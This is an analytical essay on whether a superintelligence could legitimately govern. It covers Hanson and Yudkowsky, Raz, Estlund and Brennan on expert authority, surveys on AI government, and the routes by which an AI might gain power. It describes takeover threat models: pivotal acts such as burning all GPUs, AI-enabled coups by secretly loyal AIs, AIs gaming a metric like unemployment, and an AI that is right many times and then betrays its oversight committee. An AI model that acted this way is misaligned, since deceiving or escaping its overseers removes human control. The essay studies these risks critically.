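In 2008, Hanson mocked Yudkowsky's plan as a saga in which a few heroes make "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky protested that the superintelligence he pictured would set up better rules, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it. He also said he would be ashamed of a story as trite as Armageddon, since the enemy in his story was his own tendency to make mistakes.

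Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since made a similar complaint. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he wrote that many public figures in AI risk, and some company leaders, talk as if they had to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to treat practical goals as religious ones, or to imagine companies shaping the world on their own. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he also warned against thinking about the risks in a "quasi-religious way". He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

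The comparison with religion no longer comes only from critics outside the industry. Amodei has an interest in making it, since a company that sells AI would rather sound sober than messianic. His complaint is more about attitude than about who should hold power. The 2024 essay recommends that a coalition of democracies gain a commanding lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperate. That would spread power among the democracies but leave other countries little choice.

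### Whether divided power would last

Defenders of a singleton say that its critics compare it with a peace that may not last. Rival powers could race to build dangerous AI, as Bostrom warned, or go to war. One of them could also win later, and the outcome of a race would then have decided who rules the world alone.

The risk of waiting depends on how likely a catastrophe is each year. If a divided world has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, its chance of lasting a century is about 37 percent. After 229 years it falls to 10 percent, the highest chance Karnofsky would give the Singularity Institute's machine of turning out well. Waiting would still give people those 229 years to live in and time to make the world less dangerous or the machine more reliable, an opportunity they would lose by switching on a flawed sovereign this year.

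The likelihood of a single winner depends on how fast AI improves relative to the leader's head start. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week, or one every three hours, whereas the world economy takes more than a decade to double once. Yudkowsky thought this overstated his view. He expected the AI to become two to six orders of magnitude more capable between the point where it could improve itself and the point where it had nanotechnology, and said his argument would still hold if a "foom", or rapid self-improvement, took two years. Six orders of magnitude over two years is about twenty doublings, or one every five weeks.

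If the leading project is three months ahead and capability doubles once a year, it is only about 19 percent more capable than its nearest rival. If capability doubles every five weeks, the same lead makes it six times as capable. If capability doubles every three hours, a lead of one day makes it 256 times as capable. Hanson's world of shareholders and trading partners is easy to imagine in the first case and very hard in the last.

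It also matters whether rivals can catch up. Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities. Progress might be smooth enough that no project could take over even if they all kept their discoveries secret. It might be steeper, so that one project would pull ahead unless they shared. Or it might contain cliffs, where a single discovery lets one project take over regardless of what the others have agreed. He put nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third. Hanson's view would gain support if ideas leaked, rivals soon matched each breakthrough, and progress needed chips, data and experiments that no project could produce alone. Yudkowsky's would gain support if one project's lead kept growing because its AI did the research that produced the next AI.

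So far the record is mixed. The leading companies have usually matched each other's public models within months, as Hanson would expect. He also predicted that AI would need a vast amount of human knowledge, and today's models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which several companies can collect. But AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' own research, which is the kind of feedback loop that Yudkowsky thought would keep rivals from catching up. The gap that matters most is also between the companies' strongest models, which they keep to themselves, so public releases are a poor guide to it.

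## Whether better judgment gives a right to rule

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make high-stakes decisions mainly because he expects them to decide better than people. Even if he is right and the AI came to power peacefully, people would still disagree about whether deciding better gives anyone a right to rule.

Plato thought that better judgment gives a right to rule, and proposed that philosophers should be kings. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* sorts possible AI futures by Aristotle's types of government and classes a single superintelligence that cares about human welfare as a philosopher king. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to Plato's proposal on the grounds that no group of people has ever shown the knowledge and virtue that ruling requires. As Rost points out, a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so people who don't want it to rule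 may need a different objection.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of how better judgment could confer authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" and answers that an authority has to be useful to the people who obey it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the account's two main conditions. First, people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by following their own judgment. A patient, for example, already has a reason to take the dose that will cure her, and a good doctor's instructions help her do it. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

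If both conditions hold, the authority's instruction is supposed to replace a person's own weighing of the reasons. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority doesn't ask whether a particular inflatable slide would do harm, because the board has already considered that.

### A drug dose and a religion

Suppose a citizen gets 70 out of 100 choices of drug dose right and an AI gets 95 right. The AI then easily meets Raz's first condition.

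The same figures show why he wants the instruction to replace her judgment. Suppose each choice is between two doses, and the AI's mistakes are independent of hers. They will disagree 32 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70), and the AI will be right in 89 percent of those disagreements. If she always obeys it, she gets 95 percent of doses right. If she treats its advice as one more opinion and overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 82.5 percent right.

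Raz's second condition depends on how much it matters that she decides for herself. He doesn't quantify this, but a simple version would give a right decision a value of 1, a wrong one 0, and making it herself an extra value *v*. Deciding for herself is then worth 0.70 + *v* on average and following the AI 0.95, so she should follow the AI if *v* is less than 0.25.

For a drug dose, *v* might be 0.01. Deciding for herself is then worth 0.71, so she should do what the AI says. For a choice of religion, she might put *v* at 0.5 because she thinks a faith adopted on instructions would hardly be hers. Deciding for herself is then worth 1.20. Following even an infallible AI would be worth only 1.00, so no improvement in its judgment would give it authority over her religion.

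The result for religion depends on questionable assumptions. If she believes that choosing the wrong religion leads to hell, a right choice might be worth 100 instead of 1. Following the AI would then score 95 and deciding for herself 70.5, unless she also believes that God accepts only a faith she chose freely. The calculation also puts the value of being right and the value of deciding for oneself on a single scale, but Placani doubts that people can always compare the two. It is also hard to see how anyone could have measured the AI's 95 percent accuracy, since there is no agreed list of right answers about religion.

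Political decisions range between choosing a drug dose and choosing a religion. Deciding how high to build a flood wall is much like choosing the dose. Deciding whether to flood a valley that some citizens consider sacred is more like choosing the religion, although the engineering may be the same.

### How far Raz's argument goes

Under Raz's conditions, an authority has power over particular people on particular matters. A pharmacologist who gets 98 percent of doses right has no reason to obey an AI that gets 95 percent right. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that human experts therefore lack the general authority of a government. When citizens disagree about a great deal, they either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. A superintelligence that was better than everyone at everything would remove some of this difficulty,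 since even the pharmacologist would do better by obeying it. But citizens would still need to find out which AI was that good, and this could be as hard as deciding the questions themselves.

Raz thinks people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They can check an authority on drug doses by counting how many patients recover. Rost considers this kind of track record the most promising basis for an AI's authority, but he sees a problem with it when the AI is far more capable than the people checking. Suppose an AI runs the economy and people judge it by the unemployment rate. The AI would be better than anyone at finding ways to lower the rate without making people better off, and people might need its help to tell whether the rate was still a good measure.

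Some critics think Raz's conditions are too easy to meet. A financial adviser might make you much richer if you did everything he said, but that gives him no right to order you to save. Raz can partly answer this by saying that people have a strong interest in running their own finances. Scott Hershovitz raises a harder objection, that Raz's main condition doesn't rule out "rational and expert dictators". *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this complaint more powerful than the related one that Raz doesn't limit what an authority may order. If Hershovitz is right, Raz has shown when it is wise to obey someone but has left out how that person came to be in charge.

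Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, makes a similar point about democracy. If sound decisions were all that mattered, people would have reason to put up with democracy only until real political experts came along. Rondel thinks democratic decisions have some authority that doesn't depend on how well they turn out. Defenders of machine rule can accept that many people feel this way about democracy and still ask how many bad decisions it is worth.

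### What makes an expert a boss

The philosopher David Estlund thinks the whole inference from expertise to authority is a mistake. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy. As Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a group blog, sets out his argument, the case for rule by the knowledgeable rests on three claims:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know more of those answers than others.
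3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. This makes him a more useful critic of machine rule than someone who denies that there are political truths, because he can accept the 95 percent figure for the AI and still ask what gives it the right to rule.

In *On Bosses* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he agreed that a majority bosses people just as a panel of economists would, but he didn't object to bosses as such. He said that "What makes you boss?" can have a satisfactory answer, though he thought the answer had to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

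Estlund applied this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), from the same exchange, he imagined citizens who suspect that college graduates have biases that do more harm than their education does good. He argued that, given the history, these doubts would not be unreasonable, though he didn't claim they were correct. Nobody could then expect these citizens to accept a graduate's education as a reason to obey. Majority rule does better by his standard because it doesn't require anyone to agree that certain other people know best.

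Reasonable citizens could easily have similar doubts about an AI. A company with its own interests would probably have trained it on writing by people with biases, and citizens might suspect that those interests or biases had affected its judgment. Their doubts would still count even if this suspicion were wrong.

Estlund's argument would be weaker if the AI's record became too good to doubt. No reasonable person now doubts astronomers about the date of the next eclipse. If an AI were that reliable about flood walls, it would be hard to call someone's refusal to believe it reasonable. Estlund would then be left with the claim that knowing best doesn't give anyone a right to command, and people who aren't already convinced of this may want an argument for it. But most large political decisions also involve values, and doubts about the AI's judgment on those could stay reasonable for much longer,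 because no event like an eclipse will show who was right.

Defenders of expert rule also point out that reasonable people, including anarchists and the defenders themselves, object to majority rule. If a single reasonable objection is enough to rule out a form of government, democracy may be ruled out as well, and Estlund has to explain why it deserves an exemption. His explanation, that democracy makes no insulting comparisons between citizens, seems a fair reason to prefer it when the alternatives are about equally good, but a less convincing one if large numbers of people die because the public chose badly.

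### Brennan's reply on behalf of the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan (not Ozy Brennan, who replied to Gebru and Torres) is the best-known defender of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He accepts that expertise doesn't give anyone a right to rule. Caplan, in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* on his blog Bet On It, praises how Brennan gets around this problem. Brennan makes a claim about who should not rule, arguing that incompetent people have no right to hold power over others.

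Brennan usually compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted someone by tossing a coin, the defendant could rightly complain, even though no expert has a right to take the jurors' place. Brennan thinks people who live under laws chosen by ignorant voters can make the same complaint. He only needs to claim that removing the worst voters makes the system less unjust, not that the remaining voters have earned their power.

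When Caplan first posted about this on Econlib (2011), a commenter objected that it was the same fallacy, since taking the vote from the ignorant leaves everyone else in charge of them. Another replied that if expertise doesn't justify power over others, neither does a lack of it. Both comments seem right. Brennan has shown that democracy needs a justification as much as epistocracy does, but his proposal still puts some adults under the power of others who passed a test.

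How Brennan's argument applies to an AI depends on what counts as incompetent. Suppose the standard is fixed, and anyone who decides rightly at least 60 percent of the time is competent. A citizen who is right 70 percent of the time keeps her vote, even if an AI would be right 95 percent of the time. If the standard is 80 percent, she loses her vote, but the AI doesn't automatically gain it, because Brennan's principle only removes people from power.

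The standard of competence might also rise as better options become available. A surgeon who operated today as a competent surgeon did in 1950 would be negligent. If voting is like surgery in this respect, the arrival of an AI that makes much better decisions could mean that every human voter counts as incompetent, and the AI might be the only one left who is qualified to rule. This is probably the best way to turn Brennan's argument into a case for machine rule, but it has the serious drawback of treating the public's decisions about its own affairs as malpractice.

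Someone would also have to write the test of competence. The law professor Ilya Somin, in an abstract posted on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog, agrees with Brennan that ignorance weakens the majority's right to rule, but thinks the biggest flaw of epistocracy may be that people don't know enough to make it work. It would be hard to design a test that identifies competent voters, and harder to design one that identifies a competent world ruler.

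### Rost's six requirements

Rost asks what a superintelligence would need besides good judgment. He makes the case as favorable to it as he can. His imagined AI, with its limited mandate, might only check that countries obey a treaty. It is trying to do its job, and humans must renew its mandate regularly. He tests it against six requirements drawn mostly from political theory:

| Requirement | What people would need | What might fix the failure |
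|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons for its decisions that they can assess | New political theory |
| Accountability | Explanations from it, and a way to penalize it | Better tools for understanding AIs |
| Corrigibility | The power to correct it or shut it down | Technical progress, though nobody has shown how |
| Non-domination | Control over its power to interfere with them | New political theory |
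| Subsidiarity | Limits that keep it to problems lower levels of government can't handle | Legal limits that independent reviewers enforce |
| Resilience | A government that still works if the AI fails | Several AIs that check one another |

Rost thinks the failures on accountability and corrigibility may depend on the present state of technology. The other four are structural, meaning they would affect any AI of this kind. He considers two of these, subsidiarity and resilience, hard but familiar problems of institutional design. He thinks existing theory on legitimacy and on Pettit's non-domination doesn't cover so large a gap in ability between an AI and humans.

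The failure on subsidiarity is the easiest to picture. If the AI handles treaties well, legislatures may vote to give it authority over trade and then migration. In a crisis, it may act outside its mandate, and people will be inclined to forgive it if it succeeds. Each step could be legal, and together they would give an AI that began as a treaty inspector something close to sovereign power.

Rost distinguishes reasons that someone keeps hidden from reasons that people couldn't follow even if they saw them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it required warnings and said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. The program's workings were only hidden, because its maker kept them as a trade secret that it could have disclosed. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be beyond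 human minds, because he thinks that is the source of its advantage. But some of its advantage might come from speed or from knowing more facts, and people could then check its reasons slowly. Rost concedes that his verdict on legitimacy changes if the reasoning is only hidden.

Rost treats failure on any one requirement as enough to sink a proposal, which seems too strict, since he admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six and people put up with them. More importantly, he thinks legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together under a superintelligence, because each relies on people's ability to judge the AI's work for themselves. Suppose a bad decision has to get past three checks, each of which misses 20 percent of bad decisions. If the checks work independently, all three miss only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three depend on the same people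 understanding the same AI, they may miss the same decisions, and as many as 20 percent could get through.

### What people say they want

Some surveys suggest that the public is ready for AI government. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. Two years later, a survey by IE University in Spain found that a majority of Europeans would replace some of their politicians with AI, according to Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) puts the figure for China at about 75 percent.

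The wording of the survey question may explain much of the increase in Europe. König (*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, 2022) notes that the 2021 question was about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI. People who simply wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes.

König surveyed 1,115 people in Germany about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to running for office. Support fell as the AI's authority rose, and only routine paperwork scored above the middle of the five-point scale. About 10 percent gave middling or higher scores to AI making politicians' decisions or running for office. People who wanted experts to govern weren't noticeably more supportive than others, which is surprising if AI rule is a form of technocracy. Support was higher among people who thought government should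 do whatever satisfies people's preferences. They seem to want AI to carry out people's wishes more than to rule by its own superior judgment.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, found a similar difference between help and replacement. In November 2024 they asked people in Britain and Japan how far they would support "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5, the 990 British respondents rated help 2.12 on average and replacement 1.40, and nearly four in five rejected replacement outright. The 2,117 Japanese respondents rated them 2.48 and 2.21. The word "robots" may have put some people off. Japanese respondents who trusted the government were more favorable to replacement, and trust made no clear difference in Britain, so distrust of politicians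 doesn't seem to explain support for replacing them.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, runs an international series of surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only 37 percent think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, according to Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director. (The project's year-end review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 percent for nearly the same question, apparently a mix-up with the trust figure.) The review also reports that 28 percent would let an AI override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

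The ninth round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, is the most relevant to Estlund because people had to assume, for some questions, that AI decides more accurately than humans. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that even on that assumption, 65.8 percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. In the same round, 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. But when participants were asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding on their behalf, while 8.4 percent chose a human doing so and 49.7 percent wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided. So at least nine in ten of those who rated AI's decisions above their representatives' didn't make it their first choice, although some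 might have accepted it as a second choice.

These participants aren't typical of the world's population, since they came from an online research panel and 67 percent were under 35. In Britain and Japan, younger people were more open to AI making political decisions, so a more typical sample might be even less willing. König cites similar evidence from a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, in which people could find AI decision-making in the European Union unacceptable even when it produced better results.

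### Support in a survey and consent

Surveys like these can test claims about what people want. They show that the public isn't clamoring for AI rulers, but that some people would accept one. Surveys can't settle the dispute between Raz and Estlund, though. An unpopular AI might still help people act on their reasons, as an unpopular doctor might. Support from 90 percent of people wouldn't meet Estlund's requirement if some of the other 10 percent had reasonable objections, and a survey can't show whether objections are reasonable.

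The surveys are more informative about Raz's second condition, since they show how much people care about deciding for themselves. A common explanation in the ninth round was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This suggests that many people see choosing the rules they live under as more like choosing a religion than choosing a drug dose. They might change their minds after 20 years of good AI advice, or care less about deciding once they were out of the habit.

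Support in a survey isn't consent either. People who tick a box for AI politicians haven't seen a particular AI, don't give up anything by answering, and can answer differently next year. To consent to a sovereign superintelligence, they would have to agree to a specific arrangement that they understood and were free to refuse, and know if their consent would be permanent. Consent would also have to come from more than a sample. Even a referendum would leave out people not yet born, and it would bind the losing side to an arrangement it had voted against.

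In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, an AI virtual assistant on the state's website, as a minister and promised that it would keep corruption out of public tenders. But Rama kept legal responsibility for its work, and Albanians who dislike the arrangement can vote against him. Diella is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to an AI that no later election could remove.

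## Whether a superintelligence could govern without first seizing power

Diella got its title from an elected prime minister, who can take it away. Nobody has the authority to put a superintelligence in charge of the whole world, so its supporters have to explain how it would come to govern. It could take power, or a group of people could take power with its help. Governments could appoint it by law. Or people could leave more and more decisions to it until it was governing without anyone having decided that it should. A year before Yudkowsky proposed CEV, people were already disputing whether any of these routes could be acceptable.

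### Hibbard's dispute with Yudkowsky

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the Singularity Institute had neglected politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on wealthy organizations' $5 billion computers, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. Corporations would design their AIs to make profits, and governments would design theirs to win political and military power. Researchers with kinder aims couldn't prevent this, because organizations would buy their ideas or governments would seize them. Hibbard thought the only remedy was a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate AI. He accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process" seven years before Hughes compared its plans to enlightened despotism.

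Yudkowsky replied the next day that "There is nothing to fight over." He thought the danger was that someone would destroy the world by accident. In his view, people who fought over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because anyone who didn't know how to give an AI values would cause a disaster, whatever values they had in mind. He thought that anyone who could give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity.

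This argument has a gap, because knowing how to build a fair AI doesn't give anyone a reason to build one. Yudkowsky filled the gap by appealing to character. He found it hard to believe that anyone able to master the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Today's AI companies haven't mastered it in his sense, but they can shape their models' behavior well enough to sell them, and they have written different rules for different models. People can therefore already fight over this kind of control, even if it would fail with a superintelligence, as he expected.

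Yudkowsky and Hibbard also imagined different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied making several of them, and pointed out that people expect government workers to regulate nuclear power without thinking the job is simple. Goertzel, who was following the exchange, thought the key question was how fast AI would take off. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give a public raised on science fiction plenty of time to become frightened and demand action. He conceded that regulation would be useless if AI advanced too quickly for governments to react.

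### One enforceable regulation

Later that month, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that everyone who had ever argued with him for regulating AI had failed this challenge.

Hibbard wrote a draft within three days. It covered any machine that could learn and ran at or above a set speed, which he guessed might be 10^15 operations per second. Such a machine's only initial reward would have to be "human happiness", which software trained by experts would recognize in people's faces, voices and body language. He offered two ways to enforce this. The stricter would allow only a government project like the Manhattan Project to build such machines. The other would let private projects get licenses if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Powerful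 chips would not work together in large numbers without an inspection certificate, and treaties would create an international inspectorate.

Yudkowsky answered that "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." This was partly a comment on Hibbard's draft law, though out of context it sounds like contempt for voters. Yudkowsky thought that democratic indignation had produced a law that would kill everyone, and that Hibbard couldn't see the mistake. He argued that a machine with the goal in the draft could satisfy it with quintillions of tiny happy mannequins, and that the machine would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people with them.

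Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would connect happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, not with dolls. But as Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, put it in Muehlhauser and Hibbard's (2012) *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, "capability does not imply motivation". A machine could understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever its designers had actually rewarded.

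Yudkowsky was right about the happiness rule, but the licenses, inspectors and chip controls don't depend on it, and he had less to say against them. In the same reply, Hibbard said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. Congress's mistakes are no reason to prefer an institute that nobody elected, especially since Yudkowsky had admitted its theory was incomplete.

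Governments have since passed the kind of law that Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are specific and enforceable, but it is too early to know whether they make a safe superintelligence more likely, and restricting market access does little if a developer never meant to sell its model. Hibbard's number is out of date, since a single data-center AI chip can now perform about 10^15 operations per second.

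Yudkowsky has changed his mind about governments. He once doubted their competence, but he now campaigns for a ban on AI that only they could enforce. In 2003 Hibbard considered such a ban technically impossible and politically unlikely.

### The question of 2006

Hibbard (2005) also objected to CEV. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, he pointed out that if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic and the attempt failed safely, as planned, nothing would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence another way. The plan seemed to work only if the institute built one first, which he thought unlikely when its competitors included Google, IBM and the Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the American government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and was threatened with prison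 if he publicized his work.

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked how it would enforce its design without government action.

Any plan to protect the world from badly designed AI needs an enforcer with the power to stop people who don't accept the plan. If the enforcer isn't a government, it has to be something that can overrule governments.

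### Planning a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's later writing comes close to answering this question with the idea of a "pivotal act", a decisive step by a single group that prevents all rival dangerous AI. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI developers rely on. He chose it to be frank about how drastic such an act would have to be, because he thought anything mild enough to sound reasonable would fail to stop the next careless project.

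In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described an argument he had heard from dozens of people. In this argument, AI with human-level general ability could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepted the danger and largely accepted the prediction about other projects, but he rejected the conclusion. He argued that a group with surprising new capabilities could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and that those outsiders could then help regulate AI, so the group wouldn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

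Critch also argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The project would have to hire people willing to sabotage other companies, and such people would find it hard to trust outsiders or, as the team grew, each other. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety, and take more risks to finish first. Once the project had its weapon, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Hanson had worried in 2008 that plans for a takeover could start the fight they were meant to win, and Critch explained how this might happen inside a company.

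Critch thought humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objected to AI companies planning the shutdown. One commenter thought this missed the real disagreement, arguing that people who favor pivotal acts would happily leave the job to the United Nations but don't think it could be persuaded to care.

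In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) suggested that many countries and companies could each build part of a worldwide defense against rogue AI, with pulse devices in every region. Yudkowsky asked him to describe "the world global dictatorship" that would run them, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. Yudkowsky thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

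Yudkowsky was right that sharing out the work doesn't remove the coercion, but it matters a great deal who consents to it. Treaty inspectors also use force in the end, though the countries that signed the treaty can argue about the rules, change them or withdraw. A company that burned the world's chips would be accountable to nobody. Even if it didn't want to govern afterward, people would start making new chips, so it would have to keep watching them and be ready to act again. A group that can do this indefinitely has much of a world ruler's power.

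### Coups with an AI workforce

AI would also give a new advantage to a group that wanted to rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and that AI could do these people's jobs. They particularly worry about AIs that are loyal only to the head of a company or government, AIs with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

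Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95^100) of staying secret. If 100 copies of one AI replace them, the copies may all decide alike, which would raise that chance to 95 percent. This uniformity could also help defenders, because training the model well enough to refuse would make every copy refuse.

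This weakens both Yudkowsky's position and Hibbard's. A leader with a loyal AI could do something "small and mean" with it without destroying the world, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected. Hibbard's strict plan would put all the most powerful AI in one government project, which would suit a president planning a coup. Hibbard relied on an aggressive public movement to keep the government honest, but a government that no longer needs its citizens' labor or military service has less reason to listen to them.

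A reader of the LessWrong version pointed out that if someone used AI to take over a country and the AI then handed power to that person, it would be evidence that alignment worked. But the plotters would have to trust the AI while it seized power, with few people left to check on it. Someone who planned to install a benevolent machine by force would likewise have to rely on its benevolence when they had the least chance to test it.

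### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Power could also pass to AIs without a fight. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AIs in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the AIs not to. They hand over decisions when the AIs decide what happens, even if a human still signs the papers. When Bentham's Bulldog writes about "handoff", he mostly means handing over decisions.

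Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, starts with the small example of a programmer who lets Claude write most of a program. The programmer has to trust Claude somewhat, because it could hide a security flaw in the code. If the programmer also stops deciding how to organize the files and accepts nearly everything Claude suggests, Claude is making the decisions too. Kokotajlo compares the larger case to a kingdom with a child king and a Grand Vizier. The king has the legal authority, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier.

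Trusting an AI to be honest doesn't settle whether it should make important decisions. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and certain to leave if asked, but have such different ideas about risk that the board would regret hiring them. AIs might also make the important decisions without being able to seize power, if enough other AIs and people were watching them, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine.

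Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. Governments and companies might let AIs run their own data centers and improve themselves while the AIs could still be scheming, then insist on human approval long after the humans had stopped adding anything. One reader found the idea of handing over trust imprecise, since a company's employees could also ruin it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight and how many independent checks remain. Those are easier to measure, but Kokotajlo's distinction between trust and decisions is still useful for comparing an AI appointed by law with one that gains power gradually.

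### Appointment by law

A legislature could vote after a public debate to give a superintelligence final authority, perhaps once it had met conditions like the six set out by Bentham's Bulldog. This is the most respectable route, but it depends on people being able to refuse, and Kokotajlo's forecast suggests that they might not be. If people come to trust the AI first, then by the time they vote on handing over decisions, the AI or whoever controls it could already punish or ignore a refusal.

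A legal vote to hand over power may not reflect free consent. In March 1933 Germany's parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of its Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. The law was due to expire after four years, but a parliament with no opposition left renewed it. A superintelligence wouldn't need force to win such a vote if it could persuade most of the members.

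No legislature can appoint a ruler for other countries. If the US Congress gave an AI authority over the world, the appointment would be valid only for Americans, and the AI's rule over Brazilians would be a conquest. A lawful world ruler would need a treaty that every country was free to refuse, and if even one refused, the ruler could have final authority over the world only if someone used force.

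Kokotajlo gives a good reason why rivals might sign such a treaty. The United States and China could each want a promise that the other will respect its sovereignty, but neither can trust future human leaders to keep it. They might trust suitably trained AIs to enforce it. This is probably the most plausible lawful route to power for AIs, because each side would insist on checking them first. But both sides would have reason to limit the AIs to enforcing that agreement, and countries without advanced AI might have no say in an arrangement they couldn't escape.

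### Drifting into machine rule

Kokotajlo illustrates the third route with a scene from AI 2027, a fictional forecast he co-wrote. By July 2028, a human Oversight Committee has formal command of America's superintelligences. The AIs negotiate a complicated treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever it objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, and it ended up agreeing.

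Nobody in this story breaks a law, and the committee is being fairly reasonable each time it keeps quiet. Suppose it has objected 20 times and been wrong every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, gives a 1 in 22 chance that its next objection is right. If the committee then withholds 1,000 objections, about 45 of them would have been right, and some of those might have concerned very important decisions. The rule also assumes that the future resembles the past, which would be false if the AI had been careful to be right the first 20 times while it waited for the right moment to betray the committee.

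One reader suggested that people could also hand over their beliefs to an AI. A president might make every decision personally but base each one on an AI's briefings. This would be hard to notice because the president's powers would not have changed. Even if voters replaced the president, the same AI might still brief the next one.

If a superintelligence came to govern because people gradually relied more on its advice, there would be no violent takeover, but nobody would ever have authorized its rule. People who accept its advice consent only to that advice, just as someone who takes a taxi every day hasn't agreed to let the driver choose where they live. A defender might still count each acceptance as consent to being governed.

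### Handing power back

Drift and appointment would both be easier to accept if people could reverse them. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handoff to be reversible by law. People would also need two things that are harder to secure than a legal right: the power to enforce it, which they give up when they hand over trust, and the ability to do the work themselves.

They might lose that ability without noticing, because nothing would expose the loss as long as the AI did well. Officials who only review an AI's proposals get practice at judging solutions, but not at devising their own or acting on them under pressure. Institutions also tend to hand over their hardest decisions first, and officials learn the most from those. After 20 years, a finance ministry might still have its staff and legal powers, but nobody who had ever put together a budget.

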